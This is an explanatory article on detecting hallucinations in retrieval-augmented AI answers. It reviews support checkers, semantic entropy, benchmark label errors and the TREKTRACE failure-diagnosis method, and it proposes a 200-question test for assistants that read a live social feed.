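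Names and numbers can also match by accident. If post 3 had read "Lorry crash, 2 lanes blocked", a simple program might have taken the 2 as support for two injuries. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare each name, number or noun phrase in an answer with the retrieved text by wording, meaning and numerical value. For numbers, the score is:

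consistency = (numbers that appear in both) ÷ (numbers that appear in either)

One way to detect accidental matches is to repeat the comparison after removing the best piece of evidence, and again after stripping out features such as punctuation and extra spaces. Real support should survive these changes. A system trained with these scores reached an AUROC of 0.88 with Llama 2 13B. Removing the best evidence may be too strict for a live feed, where a true claim early in an event often rests on a single post.

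### How accurate the detectors are

Many of these detectors have been tested on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people marked the unsupported passages but missed many of them. When annotators rechecked 408 of the responses for a version called RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Accuracy figures based on the original labels therefore deserve caution, because a detector could lose points for finding a real error that the labels had missed.

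Yu and colleagues tested five detectors on RAGTruth++ and on their own relabelled set of 2,675 responses, RAGTruth-Enhance. In the table, "found" is the share of faulty responses the detector flagged, and "right when flagged" is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Detector | RAGTruth++: found | RAGTruth++: right when flagged | RAGTruth-Enhance: found | RAGTruth-Enhance: right when flagged |
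|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 72% | 85% | 92% | 78% |
| Vectara | 27% | 100% | 61% | 89% |
| Lettuce | 23% | 92% | 55% | 91% |
| MetaQA | 22% | 94% | 10% | 85% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 14% | 84% | 17% | 100% |

The four older detectors were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed most of the faulty responses in RAGTruth++. Lettuce was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which may explain why it missed so much. Yu and colleagues had to adapt Vectara, MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT to the test, which may have put those three at a disadvantage.

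Claim splitting mattered less for detecting errors than the comparison suggests. Given a single prompt to find the errors, GPT-4o mini flagged 63% of the faulty responses in RAGTruth++ and was right 86% of the time. That is much closer to RT4CHART than to the older detectors, so most of the improvement seems to come from using a capable language model as the judge. Splitting helped more with locating the errors. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the passages people had marked, RT4CHART scored 40 and the single prompt scored 8.

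The results also changed with the model used as the judge. When GLM-4.7 replaced GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART found 99% of the faulty responses in RAGTruth-Enhance, but only 66% of its flags were correct.

Contradictions were the hardest errors to identify. RT4CHART recognised only 41% of the responses in RAGTruth-Enhance that contradicted their sources. This matters for stale answers, because a support checker can catch one only if the search also returned the correction. One post then supports the claim and another contradicts it. In its first comparison, RT4CHART lets a contradiction outweigh any support. That would flag the stale answer "closed", but it would also flag a correct "open", since the old closure post contradicts it. The system would have to work out which post is newer in its second, full reading.

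Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests a much cheaper method. It asks a language model how probable each sentence of the answer is with the retrieved text and without it:

gap = (average log-probability of the sentence's words with the text) − (the same average without it)

Removing the closure posts should make "the bridge is closed" much less probable, which gives a large gap. The invented injuries depend less on the posts, so their gap should be small, which is the warning sign. On RAGTruth, the method's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.75, depending on the scoring model. With the smallest of those models, it used about 1/47 as much computing as a language-model judge. The judge was more accurate, however, and the method was weakest on short factual questions, which the scoring model could often answer from memory. The method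 also can't detect a stale or hoax post, because an answer that repeats one depends heavily on the retrieved text.

Seo and colleagues found that benchmark errors can distort comparisons between detectors. About 16% of their 1,749 examples were ambiguous or had the wrong label. After they corrected or removed these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100, and MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine detectors. Some examples were ambiguous because the statement gave a person's full name and the document didn't. For example, careful people could disagree about whether a post praising "Anna" supports a claim about Anna Berg.

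Grading one automatic judge with another doesn't settle such disputes. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), several judges measured how many errors remained after a repair step, and their results agreed poorly. The system's detection step had also missed 203 responses that people had marked as faulty, so those responses never reached the repair step.

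### Asking the same question ten times

Another family of methods ignores the sources and tests whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. If it is guessing, its guesses may vary. The best-known version is *semantic entropy*, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers a question ten times, and a program groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then:

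semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose someone asks how many people the lorry crash injured, and the model answers "two" five times, "one" three times and "none" twice. The entropy is 1.03, which is a warning. Now suppose the bridge reopened this morning, but all ten answers to "Is the bridge open?" mean "no", however they are worded. The entropy is 0, so the stale answer looks safe.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that didn't group answers by meaning. Grouping can go wrong, as when the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. These tests didn't include retrieved text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors and say it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

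Models commonly repeat the same wrong answer when asked again. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues separated the errors that models repeated across 15 extra attempts from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is roughly chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

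Retrieved text can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, gave two older 7B models documents to read before answering. Even irrelevant documents lowered the measured uncertainty. For Mistral, a probability-based form of semantic entropy fell from 5.66 to 3.73. For Llama 2, it fell from 4.15 to 3.55 in one test when retrieved documents turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A useful measure would have risen. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of seven retrieval methods, also found that retrieving more text can increase confident errors.

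*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It ran 16 detectors on RAGTruth questions with four open models and used GPT-4o mini to label which responses were wrong.

| Signal | AUROC on retrieval-based answers |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.51–0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, checking whether repeated answers contradict each other | 0.61–0.71 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.60–0.68 |
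| Probability of the answer's words (perplexity) | 0.62–0.74 |
| Best detector that reads the model's internal state | 0.70–0.84 |

Semantic entropy performed about as well as guessing for some models. The word-probability score did better for all four models and takes less computation because it needs only one answer. Detectors that use a model's internal state scored highest, but no single detector was best for every model, and people using a closed assistant such as Grok can't access that state.

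Repeating the search as well as the answer can help detect stale claims. If one of several searches finds the reopening post, some of the answers will change to "open", and the disagreement will reveal a problem that wouldn't show up in ten answers generated from the same posts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that measures uncertainty from retrieval and generation together, which improved abstention by about 5%.

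But varying the search doesn't help if every search returns the same hoax. Suppose an assistant searches ten times for Edward Crabtree, finds the fake Bondi article or copies of it each time, and repeats the story in ten answers. The entropy is 0. A support checker also passes the answer, because the article names Crabtree as the hero.

A second model might not catch the hoax either. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, and using a second model improved their detector. But the models in those tests answered from what they had learned in training. Two models that read the same fake article are much more likely to agree. The second and fourth checks are more likely to catch the hoax, because they cover who published the story and whether anyone has since contradicted it.

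### Why most flagged answers can be correct

Even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

- wrong answers flagged: 50 × 0.8 = 40
- correct answers flagged: 950 × 0.1 = 95
- share of flagged answers that are wrong: 40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%

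The detector is the same in every row of the next table. Only the share of wrong answers changes.

| Answers that are wrong | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 7% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% |
| 20% | 240 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 89% |

Benchmarks often resemble the last row. Bouke's RAGTruth sample, for example, had 300 faulty responses and 300 clean ones. If 89% of a detector's flags are correct on such a test, a much smaller share will be correct in everyday use if only 5% of answers are wrong. Errors are probably much more common in the first hour after an attack, so a flag raised then is more likely to be correct.

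Running the six checks on a flagged answer is therefore better than deleting it automatically. Withholding all 135 flagged answers would stop 40 wrong ones but also 95 correct ones. By the scoring rule used earlier for abstention, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Unflagged answers can also be wrong, as 10 of the other 865 are.

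A second detector could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, running it on the 135 flagged answers would leave about 42 flagged, and 32 of those (77%) would be wrong. But the two detectors together would miss 18 of the 50 wrong answers, up from 10 with one detector.

Two support checkers are probably not independent, though, because they will tend to accept the same outdated post. The 80% is also an average, and a support checker could reach it by catching nearly every unsupported detail but hardly any stale claims. A search for later corrections would be a better second check than another support checker. It should also cover the answers that the first detector passed, which will contain most of the stale claims.

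## Testing a whole system and finding the stage that failed

Suppose an assistant tells a driver that Mill Road Bridge is closed, two hours after it reopened. The error could have come from the query, the search or the model's reading of the posts, and each needs a different fix. Detectors that check single answers can't show which of these failed, because they examine only the final text.

A system's overall score doesn't show which stage failed. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 830 hard questions, with each model searching repeatedly before answering. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, 69.2% and 68.6%, but they usually failed at different stages. Kimi had usually found a document containing the answer when it failed, whereas DeepSeek usually hadn't. Better queries would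 therefore help DeepSeek more, while Kimi's results would improve mainly through better use of the documents it finds.

### TREKTRACE, step by step

Hu and colleagues published TREKTRACE in October 2026 to locate such failures automatically. It needs a question that the system got wrong, the correct reference answer, a log of the queries and results, and the *gold evidence*, meaning pages known to support the reference answer. A person first confirms that the reference is right and that the system's answer really is wrong. TREKTRACE then works through four steps:

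1. It checks whether the search found answer-bearing evidence. If the gold pages aren't among the results, a language model extracts the key fact from them and looks for the same fact in the pages that the search did return. A page on the same topic that lacks the fact doesn't count.
2. If the evidence is missing, a language model judges the queries. When they asked for the right subject, time and fact, the label is *retrieval*. When they didn't, it is *pre-retrieval*.
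3. The system answers the question again from the gold evidence alone. If it is still wrong, the label is *interpretation* and the reruns stop.
4. If it is right, it answers once more with the original search results restored alongside the gold evidence. If it now gets the question wrong, the label is *distraction*.

| Label | How it could happen with the bridge | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-retrieval | The model searches only for "Mill Road Bridge closure Tuesday" | The queries |
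| Retrieval | The model searches for "Mill Road Bridge open Friday" and gets only closure posts | The search engine or its ranking |
| Distraction | The model answers "open" from the reopening post alone, but "closed" when the old posts are back | The handling of conflicting posts |
| Interpretation | The model reads only "Closed until 8 a.m. Friday" and still answers "closed" at 10 a.m. | The model's reading of the evidence |

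The reruns happen even when the search missed the evidence, so one failure can get two labels. If the bridge answer gets both "retrieval" and "distraction", a better search alone would probably not have fixed it, because the model still follows the old posts even when it also has the new one.

### How far to trust the labels

Two doctoral students reviewed TREKTRACE's labels for 94 failures. Hu and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

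κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

TREKTRACE's agreement with the students had a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, that corresponds to agreeing on about 95% of the labels. In the few disagreements, TREKTRACE had reported missing evidence when another retrieved page contained it. But the students were checking labels that TREKTRACE had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. Having them label the failures before seeing TREKTRACE's labels would be a stricter test.

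Judging the queries is the least certain step. TREKTRACE doesn't try a better query to see what comes back, so a failure labeled "retrieval" means only that the original queries looked reasonable.

TREKTRACE can also assign a label by chance, because it does each rerun only once. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly from the gold evidence, and the other documents make no difference. It will fail the gold-only rerun 20% of the time, and TREKTRACE will label the failure "interpretation". Another 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, it will pass that rerun and fail the next, and TREKTRACE will attribute the failure to documents that had no effect. Running each step several times would reduce this problem but take more compute.

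TREKTRACE has a leftover category, "randomness", mainly for failures in which the search found the evidence and both reruns succeeded. Such failures do occur: when *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simply reran 213 questions that Kimi K2.6 had got wrong, the model answered 9% of them correctly.

Liang and colleagues also tested diagnosis without TREKTRACE's reruns. They labelled the decisive mistake and its cause in 1,243 failed searches, then asked language models to identify both from the logs. Their best system got both right 38% of the time. It had a harder task than TREKTRACE, with six causes to choose from and no access to the correct answer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer shouldn't expect a model to find the fault reliably just by reading a long log.

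### TREKBENCH-WILD and the value of search

Hu and colleagues applied TREKTRACE to TREKBENCH-WILD, a set of 144 questions about changing facts, taken from three existing benchmarks. The largest share, 64, came from SealQA, whose creators kept refining each question until leading models consistently failed it. Scores on this set are therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday questions.

GPT-5.4 did best, with 48.6% correct without search and 70.1% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%, but the smaller Gemma 4 31B gained only two percentage points. GPT-5.4's score without search is high partly because 91 of the questions refer to 2025, and its training data runs to the end of August that year. Without search, it would do much worse on news from after that date.

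The benefit also depended on which search tool the model used:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored lower with any other company's search tool than with no search. The drop was only eight questions with Claude's tool, which could be chance, but the 18-question drop with DuckDuckGo is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI's search didn't give Qwen a similar advantage, so the quality of the search engine can't fully explain GPT-5.4's result. A model's score with one search tool may be a poor predictor of its score with another.

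For the two leading systems, most failures arose after retrieval, and distraction was the main cause. Post-retrieval faults, which cover both distraction and interpretation, appeared in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, compared with 27.8% for faults in the queries or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 100% and 23.1%. (Google's search tool doesn't reveal its results, so Gemini searched through an OpenAI model, and its figures don't describe Google's own search product.)

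These percentages rest on few cases. They and the paper's significance tests are consistent with 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. If those counts are right, supplying the missing evidence would have corrected at most two of GPT-5.4's failures and none of Gemini's. But with only 18 cases, the true share of GPT-5.4's failures that happened after retrieval could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 97%.

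### Why other tests find a different bottleneck

Liu, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In five of their six systems, more than half of the errors occurred because the search never found a document sufficient to answer the question. On the 366 questions where only some systems found such a document, those systems answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. All six used the same search engine, so the differences in what they found came from their queries.

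Liang and colleagues attributed only 22.8% of failures to missing evidence, and in a quarter of all failures the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word. However, they kept only failures whose cause they could identify from the log, which may have excluded some searches that found nothing close to the answer.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on the BrowseComp benchmark to a wrong search direction early on, but only about 6% on the GAIA benchmark. BrowseComp questions are about obscure facts that take many steps to find. Facts in TREKBENCH-WILD may be easier to find but have outdated or conflicting versions. A question about a local bridge can be difficult in both ways, since few people post about the bridge and their posts may conflict.

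Failed searches can accompany a wrong answer without causing it, so counting them doesn't show which stage failed. In *QREF* (2026), 27% of runs in which every batch of queries was useful ended in a correct answer (11 of 41), compared with 6% of runs with at least one useless batch (16 of 259). But a hard question can cause both useless queries and a wrong answer, so better queries might not close that gap.

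Some failures don't fit any of the labels. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a question whose correct answer was a mosque called Taj-ul-Masajid. The search results listed three of the four pages that supported this answer, but the model instead opened sections of a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". TREKTRACE's first check can pass a case like this because the supporting pages' addresses were in the results. On X, a model might find a post about a closure but never open the thread, where a reply announces the reopening. A version of TREKTRACE for social media should therefore have a fifth label for evidence that the model could have opened but didn't.

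Nobody has yet shown that TREKTRACE's results apply to a live feed. TREKBENCH-WILD uses web pages rather than posts, its facts change over days or weeks rather than minutes, and all its questions are in English. The method could still work on a live feed, but it needs questions written for that feed.

### Reference answers that expire

If a tester records "closed" as the reference answer on Tuesday and the answer has changed to "open" by the time the test runs on Friday, the test marks the correct answer wrong and the stale one right. Outdated reference answers are common. Of the annotation errors that Hu and colleagues found in their benchmark questions, 76% arose because the answer had changed and another 10% because the source page no longer supported it.

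Such errors may have lowered the scores in TREKBENCH-WILD considerably. GPT-5.4 got 43 of the 144 questions wrong under the original grading, but the failure analysis seems to cover only 18 of them. Gemini got 51 wrong, and the analysis seems to cover 26. That leaves 25 wrong answers unexplained for each model, which suggests that both lost points on the same faulty questions. If so, excluding those questions would raise GPT-5.4's score from 70.1% to about 85% (101 of 119).

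A test for a live feed should give every reference answer a validity period and every question an exact time. The instructions for two of the three benchmarks in TREKBENCH-WILD define "current" as the end of a stated year, which is too imprecise for questions about a bridge that can close and reopen in a day. For the bridge, the reference answer "open" might be valid from 8:00 a.m. on Friday until the next change. The tester should check the reference answer just before and just after the run, and discard the question if the answer changed in between.

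*LiveSearchBench* (2025) finds suitable questions by comparing two dated copies of Wikidata, a database of facts, and asking about facts that appear only in the later copy. A tester could likewise save the posts about a city's roads on Tuesday and Friday, then write questions about what changed.

### Words that give the answer away

A test can also be too easy if it tags old posts "[OUTDATED]", because a model can then pick the right answer by reading the tag, without working out which post is still true. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (June 2026), Yadav removed that tag from an earlier test. Accuracy fell by 14 points for a retrieval system with a re-ranker and by 18 for another system that had no way to track time, but by only four for his system, which retires old facts.

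Yadav therefore proposes a *marker-free rule*, under which the old and new statements must be identical except for the value that changed, and neither may contain words such as "old", "new", "current" or "deprecated". One of his pairs states that a setting is 1800 seconds and then that it is 3600 seconds. An automated check rejects any pair that breaks the rule. The system can then tell which value is current only from the order in which it received the statements.

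Some values can still indicate which one is newer. When Yadav required ordinary retrieval to answer, it gave the outdated value for 35% to 40% of questions in three of the tests, but for only 15% of questions about software versions. Yadav attributes the lower rate to higher version numbers looking newer. Death tolls and match scores have the same problem, because they normally only go up.

For the bridge, a marker-free pair would be "Mill Road Bridge is closed" and "Mill Road Bridge is open", with different timestamps. "Reopened" would be a marker because it implies an earlier closure. Half of the pairs should go from open to closed, so that an assistant can't do well by always answering "open". A full test should also include pairs with markers, because real posts contain words like "reopened" and a good assistant should use them. The marker-free pairs test whether it can use the timestamps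 alone.

### A 200-question test for a live feed

The following design covers the main failures with 100 trap questions and 100 controls, split evenly among four kinds:

| Kind | Trap (25 questions) | Control (25 questions) | Error the trap can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new posts | "Is Mill Road Bridge open?", with a closure post and a later post that it is open | The same question, with a closure post that still holds | Stale answer |
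| People with one name | "What is campaign leader Anna Berg's job?", with posts about her and a dentist of the same name | The same question, with posts about the campaign leader only | Identity misattribution |
| Accounts that don't exist | "What did this account post today?", with an invented account name | The same question about a real account that posted today | Fabrication |
| Questions no post answers | "Why did the bridge close?", with posts that only complain about queues | The same question, with one post that gives the reason | Fabrication |

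The controls catch assistants that pass the traps by using a shortcut. An assistant that always declines to answer would make no errors on the last two kinds of trap, but it would fail every control. In about ten of the old-and-new traps, someone should repost the old claim after the change, so that an assistant can't pass by always choosing the newest post.

Most of this test should run on a stored collection of posts. *SoMe* (2025) tested social media agents this way, giving them a database of posts and tools to search it by topic, place, time or user. The tester can then remove the one post that answers a question and be certain that no other post does. The tester can also write the posts about both Anna Bergs. These invented posts should stay in the database, because publishing them on X would mislead real people. Hu and colleagues take a similar precaution by marking their false documents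 as synthetic.

A stored collection doesn't test X's own search, so the tester should also use a smaller live set of real posts. With the live set, the tester can't be sure that no post answers a question, because the search sometimes misses existing posts. The tester should also look up each invented account name immediately before and after the run, in case somebody has registered it. Recently deactivated accounts are unsuitable because their owners may come back, and X gives them 30 days to reverse a deletion (*Honoring user intent*).

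Each wrong answer then needs two marks, one for the type of error and one for the stage that failed. Every answer, including correct ones, also needs a mark for its source credits. TREKTRACE's four labels don't fit questions without an answer, because those questions have no gold evidence to use in a rerun. For these questions, the tester can record whether the search returned nothing or only irrelevant posts, and Nous Research's "degraded" flag if the system uses it.

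### Recording a run before the posts disappear

The public Grok account doesn't show its searches, so a full diagnosis requires xAI's developer tool. xAI returns the full list of sources by default, and TREKTRACE's first step can use that list. xAI also reports the number of posts fetched, but this is less useful because it includes duplicates. A count of 44 may include far fewer than 44 different posts.

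| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The exact question, with date, time and time zone | Fixes which answer was correct |
| The model version, instructions, tools, and account and date limits | Allows another run with the same setup |
| Every query and its results, in order | Separates query faults from search faults |
| The text, author and time of each post, and any image the model saw | Allows the reruns without a new search |
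| The full answer and its links | Allows other people to grade it |
| The reference answer, its validity period and the post that supports it | Shows whether the reference has expired |
| The grades, stage labels and result of every rerun | Allows other people to check the diagnosis |

Nobody can repeat a live search exactly, even with the same settings. xAI's date limits cover whole days in UTC, so a search on Friday evening can't exclude just the posts made after 10 a.m. that day. Popularity rankings will also have changed, and some posts will be gone. Repeating a run therefore means giving the model the saved posts in their original order, with search switched off. This tests how the model reads the posts, but not how it searches.

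X's rules limit how long a tester can keep those posts. X's *Privacy and control are essential* requires anyone who stores posts to delete or change their copies when the originals are deleted or changed. X's *Developer Agreement* sets a 24-hour deadline for posts that X has suspended or removed, and requires developers who lose access to delete all X data within ten business days. X offers Enterprise customers a stream of notices about deleted, edited and withheld posts, which testers can use to find test questions that have lost their evidence.

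The tester should do all reruns on the day of the test, while the posts still exist. Afterwards, the tester can keep the questions, grades and post IDs. X's *Restricted use cases* allows people working on behalf of academic institutions to share unlimited post IDs for non-commercial research, but an ID can't bring back a deleted post. Only the posts the tester wrote for the stored collection will remain fully available, which is another reason to run most of the test on that collection.

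### How precise is a rate from 200 questions?

Suppose the assistant gets 20 of the 200 questions wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the questions are independent, the approximate 95% range is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.10 ± 0.042

The true rate on questions like these is plausibly between about 6% and 14%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, or 800. The 10% also applies only to this mix of traps and controls. It isn't an estimate of how often the assistant is wrong in everyday use, because ordinary users ask fewer trick questions.

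The range for each kind of trap is much wider. If an assistant makes no errors on the 25 name traps, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 11%, because at that rate it would make no errors about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). A developer who cares mostly about misidentified people should therefore write more name questions instead of spreading 200 questions evenly across the kinds of trap.

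Comparing two assistants on the same questions is more informative than comparing their separate ranges. Suppose one gets 30 wrong and the other 20. Only the questions that exactly one of them got wrong help to show which is better:

| Both wrong | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Chance of a split this uneven if they are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 18 | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |

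Both rows have the same totals, but only the second gives good evidence of a difference by the exact McNemar test, which Hu and colleagues also used.

Repeating questions adds less evidence than writing new ones. If the 200 answers come from 20 questions asked ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 36 independent answers (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The margin of error around a 10% error rate grows from about 4 percentage points to about 10. The same problem applies to 200 different questions about a single attack, since one widely copied hoax could cause many of the errors.
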